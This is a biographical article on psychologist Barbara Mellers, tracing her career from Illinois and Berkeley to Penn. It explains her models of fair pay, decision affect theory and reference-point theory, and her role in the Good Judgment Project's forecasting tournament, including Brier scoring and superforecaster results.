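# Barbara Mellers: a professional biography, from judgment and decision research to the Good Judgment Project

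## Education and university posts, 1974 to 2011

Barbara Mellers is an American psychologist who studies how people make judgments and choices. She is the I. George Heyman University Professor at the University of Pennsylvania (Penn), with appointments in the psychology department and the marketing department of the Wharton School, Penn's business school. People outside her field know her mainly for the Good Judgment Project, a team she led with the political psychologist Philip Tetlock that won a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. Before that project, she spent about thirty years studying other problems, including what makes a division of money seem fair and why the same person gives contradictory answers to what looks like a single question.

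### What judgment and decision research is

Judgment and decision research is the study of how people estimate, value and choose, and of how this differs from following the rules of logic and probability. In *Sharing is Caring*, a podcast interview from the Alliance for Decision Education, Mellers defined a judgment as a single evaluation, such as a prediction, a rating of a job applicant or a report of how happy one feels right now. She defined a decision as a choice between at least two options.

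Researchers in judgment and decision making ask how people should choose if they want to respect logic, probability and a few reasonable axioms (normative), how people actually choose (descriptive), and how to help them choose better, given that standard and their known errors (prescriptive). Mellers teaches the subject under the same three headings in her Penn seminar, according to the course description in the Wharton School's *Barbara Mellers*.

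An example she gave in the interview connects the three questions. One bet offers a 90% chance of winning $10, and another offers a 10% chance of winning $90. Losing pays nothing, so each bet is worth $9 on average (0.9 × $10 and 0.1 × $90). When researchers ask people to pick one, most take the safer bet. But when asked to imagine owning both and name the lowest price they would accept for each, people put the higher price on the risky one. Under a normative theory, this reversal should not occur, because the option a person prefers should also be the one worth more to that person. Descriptive researchers document the reversal and try to explain it.

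Mellers uses "bias" to mean a systematic tendency of this kind, not prejudice. On the prescriptive question, she tells her students to learn the normative models, the biases, and which kinds of training reduce those biases, and to arrange their surroundings so that the right choice is easy. She said in the same interview that most of her own work had been descriptive, and that she had turned to improving decisions only in the last decade or so. Her work up to 2011 was almost entirely descriptive.

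### Berkeley and Illinois, 1974 to 1981

Mellers earned a BA in psychology at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1974. One of her teachers there was William Meredith, a specialist in the statistics of psychological measurement. His best-known work gave researchers a way to tell which features of a set of measurements change over time and which stay constant. Mellers later became his colleague, and after his death in 2006 she helped write the University of California Academic Senate's memorial, *William M. Meredith*, in which she remembered him as a patient and inspiring teacher.

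Mellers's *Vita* (2026) lists nothing for the three years between her BA and 1977, when she began a three-year traineeship in measurement funded by the National Institute of Mental Health. By then she was presumably at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign, where she earned an MA in 1978 and a PhD in 1981, both in psychology. In her dissertation, *Equity Judgment* (1981), she tested mathematical models of how people divide salaries fairly.

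Mellers's adviser was Michael Birnbaum, according to the Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Barbara Ann Mellers*. Birnbaum (2026) records in his *Brief Vita* that he arrived at Illinois as an assistant professor in 1974, had tenure two years later and headed the division of measurement and industrial psychology in 1980. In 1976 he published a satirical "polynomial law of sensation" in *American Psychologist* under the name Sue Doe Nihm. The earliest publication that Mellers claims is a note on "Nihm's law" in the same journal a year later, signed Ima Göst Ryeta.

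On her Penn psychology page, *Barbara Mellers*, Mellers describes her training as cognitive psychology in which she manipulates and controls variables in an experiment, then builds a mathematical model of the process that produced the answers. A study by Birnbaum and another of his students shows how this was done at Illinois while she was there. In *Source Credibility in Social Judgment*, Birnbaum and Stegner (1979) asked people to estimate what hypothetical used cars were worth. Participants saw a car's list value, an estimate from somebody who had examined it, or both. The experimenters varied how much the examiner knew about cars and whether he was a friend of the buyer, a friend of the seller or neutral. They also varied the question, asking for the most a buyer should pay, the least a seller should accept, or the true value. A model of how people weigh expert but possibly biased advice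 had to fit the answers across many combinations of these variables, which made a wrong model easier to detect.

Her first paper with Birnbaum, in 1978, was part of a dispute over measurement. An experimenter might ask people to lift pairs of weights and judge the "difference" in heaviness within each pair on some trials and the "ratio" on others. If one pair feels like 2 and 1 on some inner scale and another feels like 9 and 6, the differences are 1 and 3, so the second pair should get the larger "difference" judgment. The ratios are 2 and 1.5, so the first pair should get the larger "ratio" judgment. People who really made both comparisons would therefore rank the pairs in two different orders. If both sets of answers give the same order, people are probably making the same comparison whatever the instructions.

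Several experiments found that people rank pairs of things in the same order whether they judge ratios or differences, and Birnbaum (1980) counted his 1978 paper with Mellers among them. He and his colleague Clairice Veit favored the explanation that people subtract in both cases. Many qualities have no natural zero, and a ratio has no meaning without one, so people judge the difference instead. For example, Hagerty and Birnbaum (1978) noted that nobody can say how many times more "easterly" Philadelphia is than Denver without first choosing a place with zero easterliness.

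This design is close to that of the two bets. In both cases, the researcher asks closely related questions in different words, compares the order of the answers, and infers the mental process behind them. Mellers later applied this method to gambles in several papers from the early 1990s.

The field was then very small. The Society for Judgment and Decision Making, now its main scholarly body, first met in St. Louis in 1980. Its meetings now draw hundreds of people, but Birnbaum (2025), in *A Few Remarks on History of JDM Research and Web-Based Studies*, recalled a few dozen at the first. His notes on that meeting name Mellers among his students, and she apparently attended.

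### Berkeley, Ohio State and Haas, 1981 to 2010

Short biographies of Mellers compress the next three decades and sometimes lose part of them. In the Alliance for Decision Education's *Barbara Mellers, Ph.D*, for instance, she has a decade at Berkeley as a professor of marketing and organizational behavior and six years at Ohio State University. That leaves out her first and longest post, fourteen years in Berkeley's psychology department, and stretches the eight years of the second. The dates that Mellers gives herself are these:

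| Years | Post |
|---|---|
| 1981–1995 | Assistant to full professor of psychology, University of California, Berkeley |
| 1995–1996 | Visiting professor, Ohio State University |
| 1996–2002 | Professor of psychology, Ohio State University |
| 2002–2010 | Professor of marketing and organizational behavior, Haas School of Business, Berkeley |
| 2004–2010 | Milton W. Terrill Chair of Business Administration, held at Haas |
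| 2005–2006 | Visiting scholar, Russell Sage Foundation, New York |
| 2010–2011 | Visiting professor, University of Pennsylvania |
| 2011– | I. George Heyman University Professor, University of Pennsylvania |

Mellers does not say when Berkeley promoted her to associate professor and then to full professor. She may still have been an assistant professor in 1984–85, when she held a fellowship for junior faculty, but this is weak evidence. She also lists a Berkeley research grant for 1980, a year before she took up her post there and received her doctorate. Either she had some tie to Berkeley before 1981 or the date is a mistake.

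At Berkeley she continued the Illinois program, often with Birnbaum as a long-distance co-author. Mellers and Birnbaum (1982), in *Loci of Contextual Effects in Judgment*, studied how surrounding items change a judgment. Her own everyday example is the basketball player who looks short on the court and tall at a cocktail party. The question was whether the player really looks shorter on the court or people see the same height and choose a different word for it. In the experiments, people judged the darkness of dot patterns. The first confirmed that the spacing of the patterns in the set changed the judgments, in much the same way whether people rated darkness in categories or assigned numbers freely. In the second, people judged "differences" and "ratios" of darkness between patterns, to test whether context had changed the impression itself or only the step from impression to answer.

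Two years later Mellers, Davis and Birnbaum (1984) returned to the lifted weights in *Weight of Evidence Supports One Operation for "Ratios" and "Differences" of Heaviness*. Birnbaum and Veit had found one rank order, but another research group, using different weights, procedures and designs, had reported two. Mellers and her co-authors varied the experimental conditions to find the source of the disagreement, and concluded that the evidence supported a single operation. Mellers and Birnbaum published fifteen papers together between 1978 and 1995.

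In 1985 the National Science Foundation gave her a five-year award for young investigators, which supported her work on memory and cognition. It then funded "Discrepancies Between Judgment and Choice" (1989–91), on the problem of the two bets, and, in 1994, a project on the rational and emotional sides of risky decisions. That same year she began a study of California lottery winners with Birnbaum and two senior figures in the field, Ward Edwards and R. Duncan Luce. She was also supervising doctoral students by this time. The Mathematics Genealogy Project lists only one, Elizabeth Hartka, who finished at Berkeley in 1989 and wrote two papers with Mellers on fair allocation and selection.

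Mellers went to Ohio State as a visitor in 1995 and became a professor there a year later. Her time there is usually given as six years, but it is seven counting the visit. Emotion became central to her research there. She and the Israeli psychologist Ilana Ritov won funding to study how people react to the outcomes of risky options, and in 1997 they and two colleagues published decision affect theory, a model of how good or bad an outcome feels.

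She returned to Berkeley in 2002, this time to a chair of business administration at the Haas School of Business. Her background in cognitive psychology suited the post, since marketing scholars study choices and prices, and one of her subjects was consumers' sense of a fair price. From 2003 to 2006 she shared a National Science Foundation grant with the economist George Akerlof and others to develop an Experimental Social Science Laboratory at Berkeley. She was the laboratory's executive director from 2006 to 2008.

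### The move to Penn

Mellers moved with her husband, Tetlock, who also held a chair at Haas. Penn's student newspaper, The Daily Pennsylvanian, reported in *U. appoints two new 'path-breaking' professors* that the couple, married for almost twenty years, left Berkeley for Philadelphia over the summer of 2010 and taught at Penn as visiting professors from September. Mellers may not have fully left Haas by then, because when Penn announced the permanent appointments in December, it still described her as "currently" the Terrill professor.

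Penn's president, Amy Gutmann, and its provost, Vincent Price, announced the appointments on December 9, 2010. That date is inferred from the University of Pennsylvania Almanac, where *Two New PIK Professors* gives the day as "last Thursday" and *Issue Contents* (2010) dates the issue Tuesday, December 14. Mellers became the eleventh Penn Integrates Knowledge (PIK) professor and Tetlock the twelfth. Both appointments took effect on January 1, 2011, according to Penn Today's *Penn announces two new PIK professors*.

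Gutmann had started the PIK program in 2005 to recruit scholars whose research and teaching cross disciplines. Each holds a joint appointment in two of Penn's schools. Donors endow the chairs. The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Berger to be 10th PIK professor* (2009) put each endowment at $5 million, which pays the professor's salary and helps to start the research. Because the chairs did not depend on the ordinary budget, Gutmann could keep hiring through the recession, when hiring freezes were common. Stephen J. Heyman, a Wharton graduate and partner in an Oklahoma oil and gas firm, endowed Mellers's chair and named it after his father. Her appointment was in the psychology department of the School of Arts and Sciences and the marketing department at Wharton. She and Tetlock were the first PIK professors in the business school.

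In the announcement carried by Penn Today, Gutmann explained the choice by citing what Mellers's research had revealed about consumer choice, cooperation and personal preference. Price said that her work "crosses the boundaries of traditional disciplines" and named justice, risk management and behavioral economics as areas it had illuminated. Her career shows more clearly than this routine praise why a chair split between psychology and marketing suited her. She had spent twenty-one years in psychology departments and eight in a business school, and had published on salaries, gambles and prices.

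Tetlock's chair, the Leonore Annenberg University Professorship, spanned psychology and management. His best-known book, *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), drew on a twenty-year study of more than 82,000 predictions by 284 experts, and argued that expert forecasts of political and economic trends were no more reliable than those of non-experts. The book came from his own research, and he and Mellers, his wife, had mostly worked separately. Mellers lists eight publications with him up to 2010, and they wrote only one of these, a 2002 essay on the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, without other co-authors.

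The couple told the student newspaper that their first project at Penn would examine the accuracy of political forecasts. They planned to follow the judgments of perhaps thousands of people over several years and look for biases such as overconfidence, the tendency to rate one's own skill too highly. Tetlock called it the biggest collaboration of their careers, and Mellers said they would be looking for a lot of students to help. The plan became the Good Judgment Project in 2011, with a contract from the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the US agency that sponsored the tournament.

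## Research on fairness, emotion and choice

### Fair pay and relative standing

Theories of fair pay have long started from the principle, which goes back to Aristotle, that rewards should be proportional to merit. In *Judgments of Distributive Justice*, Bar-Hillel (1992) quotes a version that the sociologist George Homans published in 1961. If two people have standings P1 and P2 and receive rewards R1 and R2, the division is just when P1/P2 = R1/R2, so somebody with twice the merit should earn twice the salary.

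Mellers tested this rule in the four experiments of her dissertation. In some tasks, people set the year's salaries for hypothetical faculty members with different merit ratings by dividing a sum of money among them. In others, they compared one person's merit and salary with those of colleagues and rated how unfair the arrangement was to that person.

People did not divide the money proportionally. A person of low merit got a larger share when there was little money to divide than when there was a lot. The same person also did better relative to a given colleague when four people shared the money than when two did. Salary did not rise in a straight line with merit, and the shape of the curve depended on how the merit ratings were spread within the group. This last result is the hardest to reconcile with the Aristotelian rule. A difference between how people perceive merit and how the ratings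 measure it could explain a single curve, but not one that changes from group to group.

Mellers proposed that a salary seems fair when its relative standing among the salaries matches the person's relative standing in merit. She took her measure of standing from range-frequency theory, which the psychologist Allen Parducci had developed in the 1960s. In the form that Mellers and Birnbaum (1983), in *Contextual Effects in Social Judgment*, used for a fixed range, it amounts to:

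standing = w × F + (1 − w) × S

Here F is a person's rank in the group, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. S is the person's position between the lowest and highest values, also from 0 to 1, and w is the weight that people give to rank.

An invented example shows how the two rules differ. Two departments each have five professors, including one with a merit rating of 7. In both, ratings run from 5 to 10 and the pay scale rises evenly from $40,000 to $80,000. Under the proportional rule, professors earn $8,000 per point of merit. The other rule gives equal weight to rank and range.

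| The professor rated 7 | Department A | Department B |
|---|---|---|
| All merit ratings | 5, 5.5, 6, 7, 10 | 5, 7, 8, 9, 10 |
| Position in the range (S) | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Rank (F) | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Relative standing | 0.575 | 0.325 |
| Fair salary, relative standing | $63,000 | $53,000 |
| Fair salary, proportional rule | $56,000 | $56,000 |

A professor has the same merit in two departments but ranks second best in one and second worst in the other. Under Mellers's rule, this difference in rank is worth $10,000.

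Later work on salary satisfaction supports the range-frequency part of Mellers's account. In *Contextual effects in salary satisfaction*, Birnbaum and Rouvere (2023) asked people how satisfied they would be with various salaries, and varied what others earned for the same work. Of the six theories they compared, only range-frequency theory was consistent with all the results. In a follow-up, *Range-frequency models of within-subjects contextual effects*, Birnbaum and Rouvere (2025) found that satisfaction also depends on how underpaid a person is compared with how underpaid others are. Mellers's 1981 model of unfairness has a very similar step, in which people judge the gap between a person's standing in merit and in salary against the other gaps they have seen. The experiments were new, but Birnbaum was Mellers's adviser, so they are not independent support.

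People can reject strict proportionality between work and pay and still want pay to follow merit. In *Trade-Offs in Fairness and Preference Judgments*, Ordoñez and Mellers (1993) showed 70 Berkeley undergraduates pairs of imaginary societies, each drawn as a scatterplot of salaries against an index of work. The societies differed in their lowest salary, average salary, spread of salaries, and how closely salary tracked work. This last factor best predicted which societies 74% of the students ranked as fair, while the lowest salary was the best predictor for the other 26%. When students were asked where they would prefer to live, the figures were 50% for how closely salary tracked work and 44% for the lowest salary. So a good number of students seem to have thought one society fairer but preferred another with a higher lowest salary. The design may have exaggerated the importance of merit,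 since the correlation between work and salary was either about 0.2 or above 0.78, a difference that would be easy to see on a scatterplot.

### Decision affect theory

Comparison is also central to Mellers's work on emotion. In the 1980s, economists and decision theorists added regret and disappointment to their theories of choice, but assumed these feelings without measuring them. In *Decision Affect Theory* (1997), Mellers, Schwartz and colleagues measured them directly in two experiments with gambles.

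In the first, 67 Berkeley undergraduates watched a pointer spin over a pie chart and stop on one of two outcomes. They then rated how they felt, from 50 (extremely elated) to −50 (extremely disappointed). One outcome was always $0. The other was a win or loss of between $5.40 and $56.70, with a chance of between 9% and 94%. The students believed their winnings would determine their pay, but everybody received $6.

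Students rated their feelings about winning $56.70 at an average of 36 when the win was very likely and 46 when it was very unlikely. Losses showed the same pattern, with average ratings of −35 and −45. An unexpected win of $5.40 even felt better than an expected win of $9.70. Students were pleased to get $0 when they had avoided a big loss, but disappointed when they had missed a big win.

In the second experiment, 47 people played gambles in which each outcome was a win or loss of $8, $16 or $32. The average rating for winning $8 fell from 26 to 0 as the other outcome went from losing $32 to winning $32. For losing $8, it fell from 3 to −26. On average, losing $8 therefore felt slightly better when the other outcome was losing $32 than winning $8 did when the other outcome was winning $32.

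Decision affect theory describes these patterns with one equation. In the notation of Mellers (2004), in *Pleasure, Utility, and Choice*, the feeling about outcome A of a gamble whose other outcome is B is:

R_A = J[u_A + d(u_A − u_B) × (1 − s_A)]

- R_A is the rated feeling about A.
- u_A and u_B are the utilities of the two outcomes, meaning how much each is worth to the person compared with no change.
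- d is the disappointment function. It is positive (elation) when A is better than B and negative (disappointment) when A is worse.
- s_A is how likely the person thought A was, so 1 − s_A is how surprising A is.
- J is a linear function that turns the feeling into a number on the rating scale.

How people feel about an outcome depends on its value and on how it compares with what might have happened, and the comparison matters more when the outcome is surprising.

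With the values that Mellers and colleagues estimated from the first experiment, the predicted rating for the $5.40 win is about 21. The win had a utility of 26.3. People treated the 9% chance of winning as if it were 32%, so the surprise was 0.68. For differences above zero, d raises the difference to the power 1.16, which turns 26.3 into about 44.3. The sum inside the brackets is therefore 26.3 + 44.3 × 0.68 = 56.4. J multiplies this by 0.35 and adds 1.14 to give the predicted rating.

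For the expected $9.70, the utility was 30.7, the comparison term was 53.0, and people treated the 94% chance as 64%. That gives 30.7 + 53.0 × 0.36 = 49.8, and a rating of about 19. Surprise adds more to the smaller win, although the larger one has the higher utility.

The same values predict a lower rating for a result when the missed outcome was better. If a player had a 9% chance of winning and gets $0, the predicted rating is about −6 when the missed prize was $5.40 and about −17 when it was $56.70. If the chance of winning the $56.70 was 94%, the predicted rating is about −39.

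In both experiments, the equation left less than 1% of the variation in the average ratings unexplained, but this is less impressive given that each fit used 20 adjustable values, for 100 averages in the first experiment and 156 in the second. Mellers and her colleagues also had to change the form of d. In the first experiment, disappointment grew with the size of the missed prize. In the second, people mostly cared whether they had got the better or the worse outcome, so d took only two values, 29 for the better outcome and −41 for the worse. The researchers suggested that people pay more attention to the missed outcome when they get nothing. This may be right, but it means that the theory does not specify in advance how disappointment will grow. The effects of surprise and comparison are clear in the raw averages, so they do not depend on how the equation was fitted.

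These effects also appear outside the laboratory. *Choice and the Relative Pleasure of Consequences* (Mellers, 2000) describes studies in which dieters, students awaiting grades and women awaiting pregnancy tests predicted how they would feel about each possible result and later reported how they did feel. The dieters were slightly pleased to beat their weekly goal by a pound and quite unhappy to miss it by a pound. In a spelling bee, students overestimated how often they were right, which made their successes less surprising and their failures more so. The equation implies that they enjoyed the task less than equally good spellers with a more accurate view of their own performance would have.

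### From feelings to choices

The next step was to ask whether people choose by these feelings. Mellers, Schwartz and Ritov proposed in 1999 that they do, in a theory called subjective expected pleasure. A person facing a gamble imagines how each outcome would feel, weights each feeling by how likely it seems, and adds them up:

expected pleasure = s_A × R_A + s_B × R_B

The person then chooses the gamble with the higher total. When people also imagine what the rejected gamble might have paid, R_A includes an additional term for regret.

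In expected utility theory, people instead weight and add the utilities. An outcome then has the same utility however likely it was and whatever else might have happened, whereas its pleasure depends on both. Still, the two rules are closer than they look. Because J is linear, it does not affect which gamble comes out ahead and can be left out. If the two beliefs add up to 1, the expected pleasure then becomes:

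s_A × u_A + s_B × u_B + s_A × s_B × [d(u_A − u_B) + d(u_B − u_A)]

The first two terms are the expected utility. The third combines the elation of getting the better outcome with the disappointment of getting the worse one. Disappointment was usually stronger. If the two were equally strong, they would cancel, and both theories would predict the same choices. With the step values from the second experiment, the brackets contain 29 − 41 = −12. In a gamble with even chances, this is multiplied by a quarter, so the third term subtracts 3 points on a scale where winning $32 is worth 32.

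A serious objection is that the emotions may add little to expected utility, the older and simpler theory, if the two theories predict nearly the same choices. Mellers acknowledged the overlap and answered with data from five gambling studies. Correlations between the predictions of expected pleasure and people's choices ranged from 0.66 to 0.86. After she and her colleagues statistically removed whatever expected utility could predict, the correlations ranged from 0.03 to 0.64, and four of the five still differed significantly from zero. Simpler emotional rules did worse overall. Minimizing the chance of regret gave correlations of 0.45 to 0.61, and avoiding the worst possible feeling gave −0.47 to 0.36.

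The reply is only partly convincing. The researchers could not fit the expected pleasure theory directly to choices, because the estimates for disappointment and regret were unstable. So they took its values from people's ratings of their feelings, and tested expected utility with utilities and beliefs from the same ratings. Mellers argued that fitting only expected utility to the choices would have given it an enormous advantage. That is fair, but it means the researchers did not test expected utility at its best. The studies show that ratings of feelings can predict choices quite well, but they are weaker evidence that people choose by consulting those feelings.

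### Reference-point theory

*Reference-Point Theory* (Mellers and Yin, 2023) differs from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 account of risky choice, in the point from which people measure gains and losses. In prospect theory, people usually compare outcomes with what they have now, which feels neutral, and losses hurt more than equal gains please. Mellers and Yin proposed that people compare a gamble with the sure option, which can itself feel good or bad. In a choice between $500 for sure and a gamble with even chances of $250 or $750, people would compare the gamble with the $500.

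How people feel about the sure option predicts whether losses or gains matter more to them. People who like it usually dread a drop from it more than they would enjoy a rise, and people who dislike it usually show the reverse. In a study of 776 people choosing between a certain job and a risky one, 84% of those who felt good about the certain job were more sensitive to losses, compared with 13% of those who felt bad about it. On this account, loss aversion, which many researchers treat as a general rule, depends on the person's situation. The other influence on choice is optimism or pessimism, the weight a person gives to the worse outcome beyond its actual probability.

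Across three studies, the theory correctly described 85%, 83% and 78% of participants, while prospect theory described 74%, 73% and 59%. But the new theory had an advantage in this comparison because it used each person's own ratings of the two options. In the job study, people gave these ratings after they had chosen, when they had some reason to rate their choice favorably. The version of prospect theory in the comparison used no personal ratings and predicted the same choice for everyone who saw a problem framed the same way. When people rated both options equally, Mellers and Yin also counted half of them as successes. Their finding about loss aversion is more informative than the percentages. The theory covers only choices between a sure thing and a simple gamble, whereas prospect theory applies much more widely.

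### Two adversarial collaborations

Mellers also helped other researchers settle, or at least clarify, their disagreements through adversarial collaboration. In this method, researchers who disagree design a study or analysis together, often with a neutral third party. Mellers took that role in two disputes involving Kahneman, more than twenty years apart.

The first concerned the conjunction error. In 1983, Tversky and Kahneman described Linda, a bright and outspoken woman who had been concerned with social justice as a student. They asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. In one test, 85% of students chose the second, which can't be more likely, since every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. The psychologist Ralph Hertwig argued that the error disappears when people are asked about frequencies, such as how many of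 100 women like Linda are bank tellers and how many are bank tellers and feminists. He thought any remaining errors came from the word "and", because "bank tellers and feminists" can mean everybody in either group, as "friends and colleagues" does on a guest list.

Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman published their joint test in 2001 as *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, with Mellers as arbiter. The researchers asked participants to estimate frequencies and varied the wording of the questions. Hertwig proposed "bank tellers who are feminists" and "feminist bank tellers", which can only mean people who are both. Participants still made conjunction errors, so asking for frequencies does not reliably prevent them. The experiments narrowed the dispute, but Hertwig and Kahneman could still interpret the results differently because the error rate depended on how the researchers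 asked the question.

The second dispute was about whether happiness stops rising with income. In 2010, Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton analyzed about 450,000 responses to a Gallup survey and reported that day-to-day emotional well-being leveled off at around $75,000 a year. In 2021, the psychologist Matthew Killingsworth found instead that average happiness kept rising with income, by a similar amount for each doubling. He had used a smartphone app to ask 33,391 employed American adults how they felt at random moments, collecting about 1.7 million answers.

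Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers reanalyzed the smartphone data in *Income and Emotional Well-Being*, published in 2023. They examined how income was related to happiness among the least happy people, the happiest, and those in between, instead of looking only at the average. Among the least happy 15 to 20%, happiness rose with income up to about $100,000 and then leveled off. For most other people it kept rising, and among the happiest it rose faster at high incomes.

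Each earlier study had therefore missed something. Kahneman and Deaton had used yes-or-no questions about the previous day, and most people reported being happy. Such questions can distinguish unhappy people from the rest but cannot show whether a happy person becomes happier, so the plateau they found was in unhappiness. Killingsworth's finer scale could detect both patterns, but his averages hid the one among unhappy people. This collaboration ended in agreement, perhaps because the two sides could explain both results with existing data. Mellers was again the neutral party, and neither of the original findings was hers. The agreement covers how income and happiness are related across different people, but not how much happier a raise would make a given person.

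## The Good Judgment Project: her part in it and what it found

### Origin and her role

Mellers dates the project to the summer of 2009, when she and Tetlock were at Berkeley and decided to apply for an IARPA contract. In *The Superforecasters*, a Luckbox magazine feature that draws on an interview with her, she said they wanted to work together on something that interested them both. IARPA told them three or four months later that they had won the contract, and by then they were leaving for Penn. Some of the money had to go through Berkeley, so Don Moore, a professor at Haas, stayed behind to direct a group of five or ten students and faculty. Mellers and Tetlock recruited another 20 or 25 people at Penn, and groups from Rice University, the Hebrew University and elsewhere joined later. Her dates are imprecise, since the couple moved a year after that summer and the forecasting began only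 in September 2011.

IARPA wanted a tournament because US intelligence agencies rarely checked how accurate their forecasts were. Mellers, Stone and colleagues recount in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* that a National Academy of Sciences report had urged the agencies to keep track. IARPA responded with the Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) program, which ran from 2011 to 2015. Five research teams recruited their own forecasters, chose their own ways of combining the answers, and submitted probabilities for the same questions, on subjects from oil prices to changes of leadership in Russia and Zimbabwe. Members of the Good Judgment team explained in Good Authority's *Does anyone make accurate geopolitical predictions?* that people often fail to beat simple statistical models even in their own areas of expertise. The team wanted to see whether training people and pooling their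 forecasts would help.

Mellers and Tetlock were co-principal investigators. Tetlock wrote the popular book on the project, *Superforecasting* (2015), with the journalist Dan Gardner, but Mellers is the first author of its main scientific papers. The earliest is *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar et al., 2014). According to its statement of contributions, Mellers and Tetlock developed the concept and design, she and eleven others collected and analyzed the data, and she wrote the draft, which Tetlock and six others revised.

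### Scoring a forecast

IARPA judged the teams by the Brier score, named after Glenn Brier, who published it in a weather journal in 1950. The score is the sum of the squared gaps between the probability a forecaster gives each outcome and what happened, counting 1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 for any other. Somebody who calls an event 90% likely also gives it a 10% chance of not happening, so the score is:

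- (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02 if the event happens
- (0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62 if it does not

A score of 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. Someone who always answers 50% to yes-or-no questions scores 0.5. The researchers averaged each person's score over all the days a question was open, so people scored better if they were right early and updated quickly.

Forecasters do best under this rule by reporting what they believe. A person who thinks an event has a 70% chance can expect a score of 0.42 by saying 70%, 0.50 by saying 50%, and 0.60 by saying 100%.

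Mellers and her co-authors also split the score into parts:

Brier score = calibration − resolution + variability

Calibration is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened, so a lower number is better. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from those that do not, and a higher number is better. Variability depends on the events, not on the forecaster's skill. For example, rain is harder to predict in Philadelphia than in Tucson.

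Suppose that 50 of 100 events happen. One forecaster says 50% every time. Another says 80% for half of the events, of which 40 happen, and 20% for the other half, of which 10 happen. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first forecaster's predictions don't show which events are more likely. The second forecaster's resolution lowers the score from 0.50 to 0.32.

### The first two years

In the first two years of the tournament, volunteers forecast 199 events. One early question was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 2012. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average. Year 1 began with 2,246 participants and Year 2 with 1,648, most of whom had returned from the first year. The participants were not typical of the public, since all had at least a bachelor's degree and 83% were men. All had completed about two hours of psychological and political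 tests, and they received a small payment for taking part, regardless of their accuracy.

Mellers and Tetlock ran experiments inside the tournament. In Year 1, they randomly assigned each person to a training condition and a way of working. Some people had no training. Others were taught either how to imagine possible futures (scenario training) or how to start from the frequency of similar past events, average several estimates and avoid overconfidence (probability training). Each training module took about 45 minutes. People worked alone, alone but able to see others' forecasts, in online teams of up to 25, or in a prediction market, where they traded shares that paid out if an event happened and the price served as the forecast.

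In Year 2, the researchers kept only the probability training and an untrained group, and reduced the regular teams to at most 15 people. They also placed 60 top performers from Year 1, the first superforecasters, in five elite teams of 12. Mellers and colleagues describe them as the top 2%, but 60 people is closer to 3% of those who started Year 1. The researchers chose the best five from each of the 12 conditions, so these were not necessarily the 60 most accurate people overall.

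Both training and teamwork improved accuracy in each year. The table gives average Brier scores in Year 2 for questions open for at least a month.

| Year 2 group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Teams, probability training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Teams, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Individuals, probability training | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
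| Individuals, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |

Superforecasters were about as accurate in a question's first week as untrained individuals were in its last. Training was less consistent in teams, where it helped only in the middle weeks, but its benefit lasted over the whole tournament. *Developing expert political judgment* (2016), which Mellers wrote with Chang, Chen and one other colleague, found that trained forecasters were 6 to 11% more accurate than untrained ones in the four years, although the training never took more than an hour. The analysis covered only people who had tried more than 30 questions in a year, so it offers little evidence about less committed forecasters.

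Most groups were well calibrated but somewhat overconfident, especially people without training. The largest errors came when people were certain. Forecasts of 100% made in the first fifth of the period a question was open were right only about 70% of the time. Superforecasters were better calibrated than trained members of regular teams, but much of their advantage came from better resolution.

Better methods did not help on every question. On September 1, 2011, forecasters began estimating the chance that a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill somebody by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20%, roughly how often such deaths had occurred in past four-month periods, and lowered their estimates as time passed. On December 11, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44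 on the question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained individuals. Constant forecasts of about 15% and 19% would have produced those scores. One miss is weak evidence against the training, because events with a 15% chance should happen about one time in seven.

### Combining the forecasts

IARPA compared the teams on their combined forecasts, so the project also needed a good way to combine them. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) describes the most successful method. The researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people who had better records or put in more effort, averaged the forecasts as odds, and raised the result to a power estimated from past data. With a power of 2, for example, average odds of 2.33 to 1 (70%) become 5.44 to 1 (84%). They took this last step because each person knows only part of the evidence.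 When people with different evidence all lean the same way, together they have grounds for more confidence than any of them has alone.

In *Forecasting Tournaments*, Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) estimated that this kind of aggregation improved accuracy by 35% over a simple average. They credited about 10% each to recruiting and keeping better forecasters, to training, and to teams and markets. The percentages have different baselines and cannot be added, but they suggest that statistics contributed at least as much as the psychological methods. Mellers co-authored the papers that developed the rule, with Ville Satopää and Jonathan Baron as first authors.

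The project's best combined forecasts beat the simple average of untrained people working alone by 60%, and the other teams by 40%. After Year 2, IARPA declared the project the winner and stopped funding the four rival teams. Some of those teams' forecasters joined the Good Judgment pool at the start of Year 3. Mellers and her co-authors later wrote that the project won by a wide margin "each year", but in the last two years no rival research teams remained, and it was competing with control groups, intelligence analysts and IARPA's benchmarks.

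The project's victory over the other teams may partly reflect its size as well as its methods. Mellers told Luckbox that her team had recruited more people than its rivals because it had better access to volunteers. The randomized experiments on training and teamwork are better evidence for those methods, since the people in each condition came from the same pool.

### Why superforecasters did better

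In the same interview, Mellers called choosing the superforecasters and putting them in teams "our best, strongest intervention". Its effect is also the hardest to evaluate, because the researchers did not assign people to the elite teams at random. They could have measured it by randomly choosing half of the top performers to stay in their old conditions, but all 60 received new teammates and a flattering title at the same time.

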